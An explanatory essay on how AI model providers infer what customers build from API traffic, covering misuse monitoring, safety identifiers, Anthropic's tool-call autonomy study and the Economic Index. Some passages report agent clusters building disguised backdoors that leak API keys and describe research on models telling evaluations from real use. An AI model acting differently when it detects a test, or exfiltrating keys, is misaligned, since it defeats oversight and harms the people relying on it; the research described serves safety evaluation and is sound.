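# Inferring downstream applications from foundation model API traffic

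## What a model provider sees, and why it needs to know more

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can be put to many uses. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, make these models and sell access to them through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text to the model and uses the answer it returns. The customer may be building a coding tool, a homework helper, or a system for sorting insurance claims. The model provider receives every request but often doesn't know what product sent it. Inferring downstream applications from API traffic means using the requests to work out what customers have built, who uses it, and what happens to the answers.

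Companies infer downstream applications from API traffic to catch misuse and to study their market. A less obvious reason is that arguments for a model's safety usually rely on assumptions about how people use it, and those assumptions can be wrong.

Several organisations usually stand between a model and the person it affects. Suppose a clinic lets patients book appointments by typing to an assistant on its website. The clinic bought the assistant from a small software firm (call it Larkfield), which pays another company for access to the model inside it. The company that makes the model and sells that access is the model provider. Larkfield, which builds a product on another company's model, is the integrator. The clinic, which uses the AI system in its own work, is the deployer, and the patient is the end user. A hospital with its own programmers could be both integrator and deployer.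 The EU AI Act has its own legal definitions for these roles.

The clinic knows whether a receptionist checks the bookings, and Larkfield knows how many clinics it has sold the assistant to. The model provider has only a contract with Larkfield and a stream of requests.

The problem is older than today's language models. By 2020 the large cloud companies were already selling ready-made services for tasks such as recognising faces or translating text, known as "AI as a service", and a customer could start using one with a few clicks, without speaking to the seller. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) examined how the seller might notice that a customer was misusing such a service. Providers charge by usage, so they already keep some record of each transaction. The paper listed patterns in these records that might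 deserve a closer look, such as a very high rate of face requests, crowds in single images, repeated searches for one person, or placards and faces in the same pictures, which could mean that somebody is screening a protest. For uses that nobody had foreseen, it proposed comparing a customer's behaviour with its own past behaviour and with that of other customers. It called these signs indicative rather than absolute, and it included no experiment. A follow-up, *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* (Javadi, Norval and colleagues, 2021), tested two of the ideas with clustering, a method that groups similar data points. Clustering showed promise for estimating how many different faces a service had processed, and it could separate common patterns of customer behaviour from unusual ones. *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (Cobbe and Singh, 2021) addressed the legal side and argued that these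 providers hold significant power because so many applications rely on their services.

A face-recognition service performs one kind of task, so its seller at least knows what that task is. A language model can perform a wide range of tasks through the same interface, but the customer has to describe the task in words, which the provider receives with the request.

### One request from the clinic

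Suppose a patient opens the clinic's website on a Tuesday morning and types a question. Larkfield's server then sends the model provider something like this, in simplified form:

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Time and size | Tuesday, 09:14; about 300 words in all |
| Account and key | Larkfield Software, billed in Ireland; one of its two API keys |
| Model | A small, cheap one |
| System prompt | "You are the appointment assistant for Hillside Clinic. Help patients book, move or cancel visits. Do not give medical advice." |
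| Tool schemas | `find_slots`: "List a doctor's free appointments." `move_appointment`: "Move a booking to a new time"; needs a booking number and a new slot |
| Message | "Can I move Thursday to next week? The cough is worse but I can't get off work." |
| End-user identifier (optional) | `b41d09e7` |

Telemetry is everything the provider can record about requests like this one. Metadata is the part of telemetry other than the text, such as the time, size, account and billing country.

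The key is a secret string that ties the request to an account, and the account shows the provider who pays. Here the name and billing country are Larkfield's, not the clinic's. A firm with forty clinics as customers might use one key for all of them, one for each, or one for live traffic and one for experiments, and the provider can't tell which from the key alone. The choice of model is even weaker evidence, because a cheap model suits simple, high-volume work but also any firm that watches its costs.

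The system prompt, the standing instructions that the integrator places before the conversation, is the most informative part of the traffic. Here it contains the name of a clinic, a job for the model and a limit. But Larkfield wrote it to steer the model rather than to inform the provider, so it left out facts the model didn't need, such as that a receptionist reads through the bookings at noon and that a salesman invented Hillside Clinic for a demonstration.

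A tool schema is the name, description and parameters of an action that the integrator lets the model request. The name `move_appointment` suggests that this product changes a calendar rather than only answering questions about it. The provider can learn from the schema what the model may request, but not how the clinic's computers will handle the request.

The task is nearly explicit in the message, which also includes a detail about somebody's health, but the provider can't tell who typed it. A receptionist with the patient on the phone might enter the same words, and so might a Larkfield engineer. It is also unclear whether the provider may study the message at all. EU data protection law gives health information special protection. Javadi and colleagues pointed out that a provider would probably need explicit consent from the people concerned to monitor such data, but it can't find out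 who they are without processing the data first. They also thought some providers might prefer to "play dumb", because EU law shielded passive hosts from liability for what their customers did, and a provider that went searching for wrongdoing might lose that protection, if it had it in the first place.

The model can't change the clinic's calendar itself, so it produces a tool call, a short structured message that specifies `move_appointment`, a booking number and a slot. Larkfield's software receives the call, may or may not act on it, and sends back a result such as "moved". The provider has a record of the call and the result but not of the calendar, so it can't tell from "moved" whether the software changed a real booking, changed a practice copy, or returned a canned reply that an engineer had written in advance. It may not even be able to tell which requests belong to the same piece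 of work.

The request also has no field for human review. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a page of advice for integrators, recommends that a person review outputs before anyone uses them, especially in high-stakes domains. An integrator that follows this advice can send the same request as one that ignores it. Timing is a partial clue. If "moved" comes back within a fifth of a second, no receptionist approved the move beforehand, although one may still check it afterwards. A four-minute delay could mean that somebody approved the move or that a server was down.

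The provider still has to work out whether this is a test. Engineers try to make their tests realistic, so a good test uses the same system prompt and tools as the real application and describes a plausible patient with a cough. The base rate, which is how common each kind of application is among all customers, helps here. If most accounts that send clinic-like prompts belong to people trying out an idea, one convincing prompt is weak evidence of a working clinic. Thousands of requests that rise at eight every weekday and fall away at six would be much stronger evidence, though an automated test can also run on a schedule.

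### The optional end-user identifier

Only the field in the last row of the table is meant to give the provider information about the end user. OpenAI calls it `safety_identifier`, and OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* presents it as the successor to the older `user` field. The integrator fills it with a string unique to each user. OpenAI asks integrators to hash the username or email address, which means running it through a function that always gives the same output for the same input but is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then see that two requests came from the same person without learning the person's name. For visitors who haven't logged in, the integrator can send a session ID instead. OpenAI recommends the field for products in which individual people interact with a model, but does not require it.

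Anthropic accepts a very similar field called `user_id`. The documentation for Anthropic's Ruby library describes it as an external identifier for the user associated with the request. It should be a hash or another opaque value, and integrators should not include a name, email address or phone number. Anthropic says it may use the value to help detect abuse. This field is also optional and stays empty unless the integrator fills it.

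OpenAI's *Safety checks* gives Larkfield's main incentive for sending user identifiers. Since the release of GPT-5, OpenAI has sorted requests to the model by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access. With identifiers, OpenAI can act against the individual user instead. It may hold back an answer while it runs more checks or, where it is highly confident of a violation, block that identifier completely. These measures currently concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, which an appointment assistant should rarely encounter. But an integrator with a wide range of users can expect a few to make suspicious requests, and it would rather have one user blocked than lose access for all of them.

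So the field exists for enforcement, and it gives the provider an incomplete picture of end users. A patient who isn't logged in gets a session ID, so she looks like a new person when she comes back the next week. Three hundred identifiers in a month could be three hundred patients, or a front desk that opened the assistant three hundred times. OpenAI also warns that identifiers don't carry over between APIs or sessions. If Larkfield adds a telephone line that runs on OpenAI's voice interface, it has to send the same value there separately, or a patient who both phones and types will count as two people. If another company forwards the traffic, it has to forward the identifier too. Vercel runs a gateway to several providers' models, and its *Safety identifiers* shows integrators how to pass the identifier along.

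The provider can use identifiers to count users and follow each one over time, and the pattern of use may suggest what sort of people they are. For example, five users who each handle sixty appointments a day look like receptionists. But even a perfect identifier contains no information about a user's age, health or ability to spot a wrong answer.

### Task, product, users, consequences

The question "What is this customer doing with the model?" can mean at least four things, and a request gives much better evidence for answering some of them than others.

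The task is the easiest to infer, since anyone allowed to read the message can see that somebody wants to move a medical appointment. The product is harder to identify because the same request could come from a website assistant, a phone line, a plug-in for the clinic's calendar or a general office assistant. The system prompt and tool schemas often identify it, and the provider can sometimes check its inference against the integrator's website. Independent knowledge of what an application is, which can be used to check an inference, is called ground truth. It is often hard to get for business traffic because so many products are internal tools with no public page.

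The provider sees only traces of the end users, such as the identifier, the hours of use, the language and the way people write. It can tell almost nothing from the request about the consequences of an error. If the assistant moves this patient's Thursday visit back by a week, the delay matters little if the visit was a routine check, but it could do real harm if a doctor wanted to see a worsening cough quickly. To judge the risk, the provider would need to know what is in the patient's file, whether a nurse reads the day's changes, and whether the clinic rings people whose symptoms are getting worse, and none of that information passes through the API.

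Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an AI agent, a model that directs its own steps and tool use, as having four parts: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. It points out that the same agent has different data access and different stakes inside a company network than on a personal phone. In Larkfield's case, the provider made the model and knows it well. It sees the part of the harness that Larkfield wrote into the system prompt, but not the checks in Larkfield's own code. It sees descriptions of the tools, and it mostly has to guess the environment. To judge safety, the provider most needs to know the consequences of the agent's actions, which occur in that environment.

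### What a safety case takes for granted

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Some steps concern the model itself, which the provider can test before release, and others concern the people who use it.

Anthropic says that the likelihood that AI models' actions could raise the risk of future catastrophes depends on both what the models can do and how people use them. In one of its illustrative cases, the models can't reliably carry out complex technical tasks, and people use them only where humans are heavily involved in reviewing the work. Anthropic can test the models' abilities in its own laboratory, but the amount of human review depends on practices in many workplaces that it hasn't observed.

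A provider can manage this gap when a model has few users. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, includes a section on deployment and usage patterns. At the time, Anthropic was using the model heavily for its own coding and data generation, and had opened it only to certain customers in a limited preview. A provider with a restricted list of customers can ask each of them how they use the model, but it could not do this after a general release.

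Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a numbered claim about external use of its models. The report deals with misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its makers did not intend. According to the claim, catastrophic harm from some forms of misalignment in external usage is "unlikely compared with internal usage" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic reasons partly that external use is probably smaller in volume and more conservative than internal use. It can count volume from metadata. But whether a use is conservative depends on what the customer has connected to the model and who checks the results, and requests are poor evidence of both.

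An outside reviewer doesn't necessarily see more than the provider does. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not separately examine the traffic or the customers.

An assumption about usage is also dangerous because it can become false without the provider noticing, whereas poor performance on a test shows up in the score. Suppose the provider's safety case for scheduling assistants assumes that a person looks at every change before it takes effect. At Hillside this is true in January. The assistant's changes go into a queue, Larkfield's software answers "moved" immediately, and a receptionist clears the queue every hour. In March the clinic loses two members of staff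 and switches the queue off. The requests that reach the provider in April come from the same account, with the same system prompt, tools and "moved" response, so the telemetry doesn't show that the assumption is now false. To find out, the provider would have to ask Larkfield, which would have to ask the clinic.

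## Anthropic's study of a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the fullest public effort by a model provider to infer how its customers use its models from API traffic. One of its aims was to find out how often a person is involved when customers let Anthropic's model Claude take actions. The researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, had Claude judge each one, and published the totals. Most of the totals are reassuring, but they are open to several kinds of error, some of which Anthropic found itself, and the errors don't all bias the totals in the same direction.

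### One call at a time

Anthropic defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Under this definition, the clinic's appointment assistant counts as an agent when it requests `move_appointment`. The researchers don't have to decide how independent a system must be to qualify, and they can collect the same kind of record from thousands of customers whose software may have nothing else in common.

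For each sampled call, Claude read the system prompt and the conversation up to that point, then scored the action for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy means the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy means it appears to be working independently. Claude also estimated things like task complexity and whether a human was involved, and it could answer "not inferable". Anthropic's privacy-preserving clustering system then grouped similar actions, and the researchers averaged the scores in each group.

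The researchers had Claude assign scores using its general judgment rather than fixed criteria, so that it could take account of circumstances they hadn't thought of. They acknowledge that this makes the scores better for comparing actions than for interpreting any one of them. An action with a risk score of 4 is probably riskier than one with a score of 2, but a 4 doesn't correspond to a defined level of risk.

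Anthropic studied single tool calls, although whole agents would be a more natural unit, because it has no reliable way to tell which API requests belong to the same piece of work. This is the session-linking problem. A provider might be able to link requests whose text overlaps, since an integrator's software usually resends the earlier conversation with each new request. But the text may not overlap when an agent starts a fresh conversation for part of a job or hands that part to a second agent.

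For *Tracing Claude Code's LLM Traffic*, georgesung modified a model server to log every request from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Even for simple tasks, Claude Code sent a request to generate metadata about the conversation, then ran a loop of requests and tool calls until the work was done. It started sub-agents through tool calls, and each sub-agent ran its own loop. The related requests were easy to group because one person had given two simple tasks, but a provider may receive thousands of such loops at once through a single integrator's key.

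People who collect records on the user's side don't have this difficulty, because they can see how an agent's calls to the model are grouped into requests and sessions, which API traffic doesn't show the provider. SyFI's *TraceLab*, a public collection hosted at the University of Washington, holds 665,453 steps by coding agents and keeps this grouping. It defines an agent step as one call to the model within a request, a request as everything from a user's input to the agent's final response, and a session as one continuous trace of work.

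In the same study, Anthropic also analysed Claude Code, where it can link requests into sessions and so see how users supervise Claude. New users let Claude work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 previous sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. A single tool call can't show this shift, because a call that runs automatically while a programmer watches the screen may look exactly like one that runs on an unattended server.

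### What the calls seemed to be doing

Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the tool calls. Customer service, sales, finance, e-commerce and other areas each made up no more than a few percent. Claude judged that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

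Human involvement was less common in more complex tasks. Claude identified it in 87% of calls on tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. It couldn't test the second explanation because it can't measure how experienced the users behind the API are.

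The clusters give a more concrete idea of the traffic. These are some of the ones that Anthropic published because their average risk or autonomy was high:

| Action, as Claude described it (shortened) | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Build backdoors that leak API keys, disguised as ordinary development | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Move containers of sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
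| Retrieve patients' medical records for users who ask for them | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploy fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Check the health of computer systems at regular intervals | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The table is good evidence of the tasks that customers' software sends to Claude, such as one involving sodium. But the provider can't tell whether a robot then moved a container or an engineer was trying out a simulated laboratory. Anthropic likewise says it can't determine whether anybody executes the trades that Claude orders.

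The risk score for trading, 2.2, also seems strangely low. An agent that trades on its own can lose a lot of money, yet the cluster scored half as high as the one for looking up medical records. Most of the trades may have been small or simulated. Or the conversations may not have mentioned how much money was in the account, so Claude had no basis for a higher score. And since the score is an average, the cluster could contain thousands of harmless practice trades and a few that put somebody's savings at risk.

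### Whether a person was involved

Of all the totals, the 73% comes closest to the assumptions that safety cases make. Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand and found that they erred in one direction. When Claude judged that no human was involved in a call, it was nearly always right. When it judged that a human was involved, there was sometimes no such person. (That is the wording of one footnote in the study. Another has Claude overestimating human involvement "often".)

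The mistake is easy to make because a transcript can contain a person's words even when that person isn't directing the model. Anthropic gives the example of software moderating a user's message. Suppose Larkfield, the firm behind the clinic's assistant, also sold a program that sorts patients' emails overnight. Every request would include a paragraph from a patient, but nobody would be involved while the program ran.

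So 73% is too high, but the study describes the error in words and not as a rate, and the size of the correction depends on the rate. Let *h* be the true share of calls in which a person takes part in the conversation, and let *f* be the share of the remaining calls in which Claude sees a person who isn't there. Since Claude rarely misses a real one, the share that it reports should be about

*h* + *f* × (1 − *h*) = 0.73.

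If *f* is 10%, the true share of calls that involve a person is 70%. The share falls to 61% if *f* is 30%, and to 46% if *f* is 50%. The claim that most calls involve a person is right as long as *f* is below about 46%.

This mistake also affects the contrast between simple and complex tasks. If Claude makes it equally often in both, the true gap is wider than the reported one. With *f* at 30%, the shares become 81% for simple tasks and 53% for complex ones. But the mistake may well be more common in simple tasks, since they include sorting and moderating messages, which are full of human text. The true share could even be 50% for both kinds of task, and Claude would still report 87% and 67% if it wrongly saw a person in 74% of the unattended simple calls and 34% of the unattended complex ones. Such a large difference in error rates seems unlikely, so the trend is probably real, though its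 size is much less certain.

Anthropic's figures for human involvement could also be too low. Anthropic warns that an agent that looks autonomous from the API may have human review downstream. For example, an employee might read every draft before it goes out, using software that never contacts the model, and those calls would count as having no human involved. Anthropic says to read its figures as an upper bound, which is right for involvement that a reader could find in the transcript. But the true share of calls that a person checks at some point could be higher or lower than 73%.

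Another problem, as the clinic shows, is that the person in the conversation may not be the person who matters for safety. A patient types the request whether or not a receptionist reviews the change, so Claude would probably find a human involved either way. But the patient doesn't know whether a doctor would want to hear about her cough sooner, and a safety case that relies on review needs a reviewer who might know.

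Similar doubts apply to the 80% of calls with an apparent safeguard. A system prompt may instruct the agent to get approval before it changes anything, but the provider can't see whether the integrator's code enforces the rule or leaves it to the model to obey. Strict controls may also exist in code and never appear in the prompt. Reversibility depends on circumstances too. Postponing a patient's appointment by a week looks reversible because the software can move it back, but the patient's illness may get worse during that week.

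Anthropic says that privacy constraints prevent it from manually inspecting the data behind these labels, and that it validated the labels against internal data where possible. Results on internal data may not hold for data from a clinic or a trading firm.

Anthropic can check a model's labels more easily for its own product. In a later study of Claude Code, it had a model classify each session by the kind of work and compared the labels with telemetry that the product records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. The record of changed lines doesn't depend on a model's reading of the conversation, so it is an independent check on the labels. For other companies' applications, the integrators and deployers hold the corresponding records.

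Another approach would be to read the agent's orchestration code, which connects the model to its tools and controls what it does next. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper with a confusingly similar title listed on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from this code without running the agent. In Larkfield's case, the code might show whether the software waits for approval before it changes the calendar, though it might not show that the clinic has turned the waiting off. The model provider, however, doesn't have Larkfield's code.

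### Half of the calls, a tenth of the products

The figure for software engineering is probably the study's best-known result, and it is easy to misread. It is software engineering's share of tool calls, which may be very different from its share of products because some agents make far more calls than others.

A provider might have 100 deployments on its API, of which 10 are coding agents that make 900 calls a day each and 90 do other things and make 100 calls a day each. Each group would make 9,000 calls a day in total, so coding would account for 50% of calls but 10% of deployments.

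It makes up an even smaller share of finished jobs. In later research on Claude Code, Anthropic found that a typical session has about four turns, and that each prompt from the user sets off about ten actions on average and sometimes over 100. That suggests roughly 40 calls for a coding job. Moving an appointment might take two, one to find a free slot and one to change the booking. If the other 90 deployments all do work of that size, the picture looks like this:

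| Unit | Coding | Everything else | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Tool calls per day | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| Finished jobs per day | 225 | 4,500 | 5% |

All three shares are correct, but they measure different things. Counting calls may be a reasonable way to see where agents do the most work. Counting deployments is the better way to see what companies have built, and a count of jobs is closer to the number of people an agent affects.

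A category's share of calls can also change when nobody has built anything new. According to an Anthropic report quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site, Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which are then labeled as distinct tasks. If an update made a coding agent read files in smaller pieces, coding's share of tool calls would go up without any new users.

Anthropic says that its sample overrepresents deployments with many sequential calls, such as software engineering, and doesn't necessarily reflect the distribution of deployments or uses. But elsewhere in the same study it treats the 50% as evidence that agents "are concentrated in a single industry". The Decoder went further and used the same number as the basis for the headline *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. In the imaginary example, a sample of tool calls would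 have led to the same headline even though nine out of ten products are outside software development.

The real distribution may look nothing like the example. Anthropic's customers could be mostly coding companies. Counting by account would help show whether they are, since every request comes from an account, but Larkfield and its forty clinics would then count as a single customer.

The safety figures also depend on whether the unit is a call or a job. If each job took 40 calls and each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 27% of jobs (1 − 0.992⁴⁰) would include at least one irreversible action. Such actions surely cluster in certain products, like those that send email, so the true share of jobs could be much lower, but it could still be well above 0.8%.

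Less than three weeks after the study, Anthropic wrote in a reply to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that no single company's user base is representative. It asked NIST to encourage more companies to publish such research and to work toward shared definitions and metrics. More publications might not help much without a shared unit, because a provider that counted calls and one that counted accounts could publish very different shares for coding even if their customers were identical.

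### Uses that never appear in the clusters

To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic leaves out any cluster with too few tool calls or too few customers. It notes in a footnote that tasks performed by only a small number of customers therefore don't appear in the analysis. If only one company used Claude to adjust drug pumps in hospitals, that cluster would be left out even if the company made 50,000 calls a day.

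Anthropic plotted the remaining clusters by risk and autonomy, and found the corner where both are high to be "sparsely populated but not empty". The privacy rule may account for some of that sparseness, because new and unusual products tend to have few customers, and some of the most dangerous products would be new and unusual. Calls from these products can still count toward totals like the 0.8%, but readers can't learn from the clusters what the calls were.

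The names of the clusters that do appear can sound more severe than their typical member. In 2026 Anthropic gave some outside researchers aggregate data from its clustering system, with advice on interpreting it, and published the advice that August. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that cluster descriptions sometimes assume the worst. The naming instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to mention even minor issues. Ordinary legal guidance, for example, may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice".

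The advice also limits how far earlier accuracy tests apply. When Anthropic first validated the system by hand, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly match their cluster's description, but that test covered only descriptions of topics, not Claude's judgments of a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state. Anthropic wrote the advice for studies of conversations, not for the tool-call study, but risk and autonomy are also judgments, so the 3% figure shouldn't be applied to them. The names in the table above, such as the backdoors "disguised" as ordinary development, deserve some suspicion for the same reason.

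Outside researchers haven't been able to settle these questions through the programme. Anthropic worked with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, the evaluator that reviewed its risk report. Each group got an analysis of roughly 250,000 conversations, none of them from API customers.

Anthropic also invited a team at Imperial College London to attack its privacy rules before the release. The team couldn't identify any users, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. This is encouraging for anyone trying to identify applications, since it suggests that the text developers write for the model can reveal the product even after being summarized. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will make rare uses even harder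 to find in future releases.

### Telling a test from real use

Many of the riskiest actions in the study may have been harmless. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations of whether a model would steal data if it had the chance. But its labels don't distinguish tests from real use, so it can't say how many were evaluations.

Some evidence on whether a model could sort them comes from research on evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers study this mainly because a model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would, which would make the test worthless. Their experiments also measure how well models can separate tests from real use by reading transcripts, which is the skill a provider would need.

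Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell evaluation from deployment, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked frontier models which of the two each came from. They reported the results as AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen deployment transcript. Guessing would produce 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts in which the model acted as an agent.

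*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the experiment with 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and 12 models as judges. Each judge answered up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript, such as whether the output was likely to serve a user or to receive a score. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each judge, because questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. All 12 judges date from March 2026 or earlier, so current models can probably do better.

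These scores are well above chance, but there are reasons to expect worse results on business traffic. Li and colleagues took their examples of real use from public sources, mostly chats and coding sessions, and say that this mixture is unlikely to match any provider's traffic. Most of their tests were well-known benchmarks, which a model may recognise by their style, whereas a good test of the clinic's assistant would look like the clinic's real traffic.

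Automated traffic can also cause confusion. Li and colleagues dropped one of the questions from the earlier study because it assumed that real use always comes from a human. A judge using that question would mistake an ordinary program that classifies emails for a test. This mistake could be very common on an API, where software sends the requests.

The judges can disagree even about a seemingly obvious clue. One transcript contained a request for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and a note that somebody would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 classified the task as practical, on the grounds that real workflows also include review criteria. The transcript came from a benchmark, so GPT-5.4 was wrong, though its reasoning was sensible.

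The style of the model that wrote the transcript also matters. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions involving each of the six. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. But when the researchers kept only the users' opening messages and let the judges write their own replies, the tasks from those sessions looked the most like tests. Claude's style had affected the first ratings more than the tasks had. A provider that set its threshold on a mixture of models and then applied it to Claude's traffic might mistake too many tests for real use.

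How useful a judge of this quality would be depends on how common tests are. Suppose it catches 80% of tests and wrongly flags 20% of real calls, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.89 allows. In ordinary traffic where 5% of calls are tests, the judge would flag 40 of the 50 tests in every 1,000 calls, along with 190 of the 950 real calls. Only 17% of the flagged calls would be tests, so the flag is nearly useless for classifying any single call.

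In a cluster of apparent data thefts, where perhaps half of the calls are tests, the judge does much better. Out of 1,000 calls, it flags 400 tests and 100 real thefts, so four out of five flags are right. That would be good enough for a rough estimate of the share of tests in the cluster, but an analyst who dismissed every flagged call would also dismiss 100 real thefts.

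## Anthropic's Economic Index: sorting business traffic by task

Anthropic's study of tool calls scored individual actions for risk and autonomy. Its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts traffic by the kind of work involved, mainly so that economists can study which jobs AI might change. The first two reports covered only Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Since September 2025, every edition has also covered the API, so outsiders can follow how the mix of tasks in Anthropic's business traffic changes.

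The method discards much of the information that would identify a product, and other identifying information was never in the requests, so the results are not a list of what businesses have built with Claude.

### From a request to a percentage

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million API transcripts from August 2025, drawn at random from customers who made up about half of Anthropic's first-party API usage. First-party traffic reaches Anthropic directly, not through another company that sells access to Claude. Each transcript is one prompt and Claude's response, and some come from the middle of a longer exchange.

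The researchers analyze the transcripts with Clio, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced and Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Claude, rather than a researcher, reads each transcript and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Claude is told to leave out private information, which Tamkin and colleagues define broadly enough to include anything that would identify a small business. If Larkfield's system prompt names Hillside Clinic, Claude's answer should be something like "move a patient's medical appointment". Leaving out the name protects the clinic, but it also removes one of the best clues to the product from the start.

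The Index then sorts the transcripts in two ways. One uses O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Claude matches each transcript to a task in the catalogue, such as "modify existing software to correct errors", and the researchers add up the tasks by occupational group. R-universe's *Access the 'Anthropic Economic Index' Dataset*, the documentation for a software package that loads the Index's data, traces the method to Handa and colleagues (2025). The catalogue has nearly 20,000 tasks, too many to choose from at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged them in a tree and had Claude pick a branch at each level. The September API sample contained a little over 2,000 different tasks.

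O*NET is useful because its categories stay the same from one edition to the next, and economists already have data on the wages and employment of the people who do each task. But the categories describe human jobs, so a request that only software would send, such as checking whether another model's answer is in the right format, may not fit any of them well.

The other sorting method derives its categories from the traffic. Clio converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the summaries into a chosen number of clusters, *k*. It assigns each summary to the nearest of *k* central points, moves each point to the average of its assigned summaries, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Claude then names and describes each cluster from a sample of its summaries, and arranges the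 clusters into broader groups.

In one example that Tamkin and colleagues take from WildChat, a public collection of chats, a user asks for a caption for a video about why local small businesses should use video marketing. The wording suggests that the user may sell marketing services to small firms. Claude summarises the message as a request for a caption about digital marketing for small businesses, which goes into a cluster called "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". The cluster's name describes the request accurately but omits the clue to the user's business.

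As in the tool-call study, Clio drops small groups. For the Claude.ai data, Appel and colleagues required at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts for most figures, and at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts for a cluster. They applied the same privacy-preserving methods to the API data. If the cluster minimum was the same, even a specialised product that 200 companies had each built could only appear as part of a broader cluster.

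These limits apply to research, so Anthropic could find out more than they suggest. For safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues switched off the minimum sizes and could trace a cluster back to individual accounts. They also ran Clio on some first-party API traffic for this purpose, though only authorised staff saw the results. Clio was cheap to run even in 2024, when they estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

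### What the accuracy tests measured

The best-known figure for Clio's accuracy, 94%, comes from a test on 19,476 artificial chat transcripts in several languages. Tamkin and colleagues divided broad categories into narrower ones and generated transcripts for each. They then gave Clio the transcripts without the labels and checked whether its clusters ended up in the right broad categories. Random guessing would have been right 5% of the time, which implies about twenty categories.

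The test is a fair check on whether the steps work together, because the researchers knew the right answer for every transcript. But each transcript started from a chosen topic, so there was always a topic to find. Real requests can be fragments, contain several jobs at once, or consist of a document with no explanation. The test also used chats, which can look very different from prompts that software assembles.

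More importantly, the labels were topics, so Clio could score 100% on such a test and still be unable to distinguish a hospital's software from an insurer's. To measure that ability, Anthropic would need requests from customers whose products it already knew, and would have to check whether Claude could name each product from the requests alone.

Tamkin and colleagues also checked each stage by hand. Raters compared 200 Claude.ai conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged as potentially harmful, with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The most common error was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation about several topics. Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that 99% of the clusters built from random conversations had accurate titles. None of the conversations in this review came from API customers.

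All of this work dates from 2024, when Claude 3 Haiku wrote the summaries and Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the clusters. Newer models probably summarise better, but the traffic has also changed, and later editions use Claude for harder judgments than identifying a conversation's topic.

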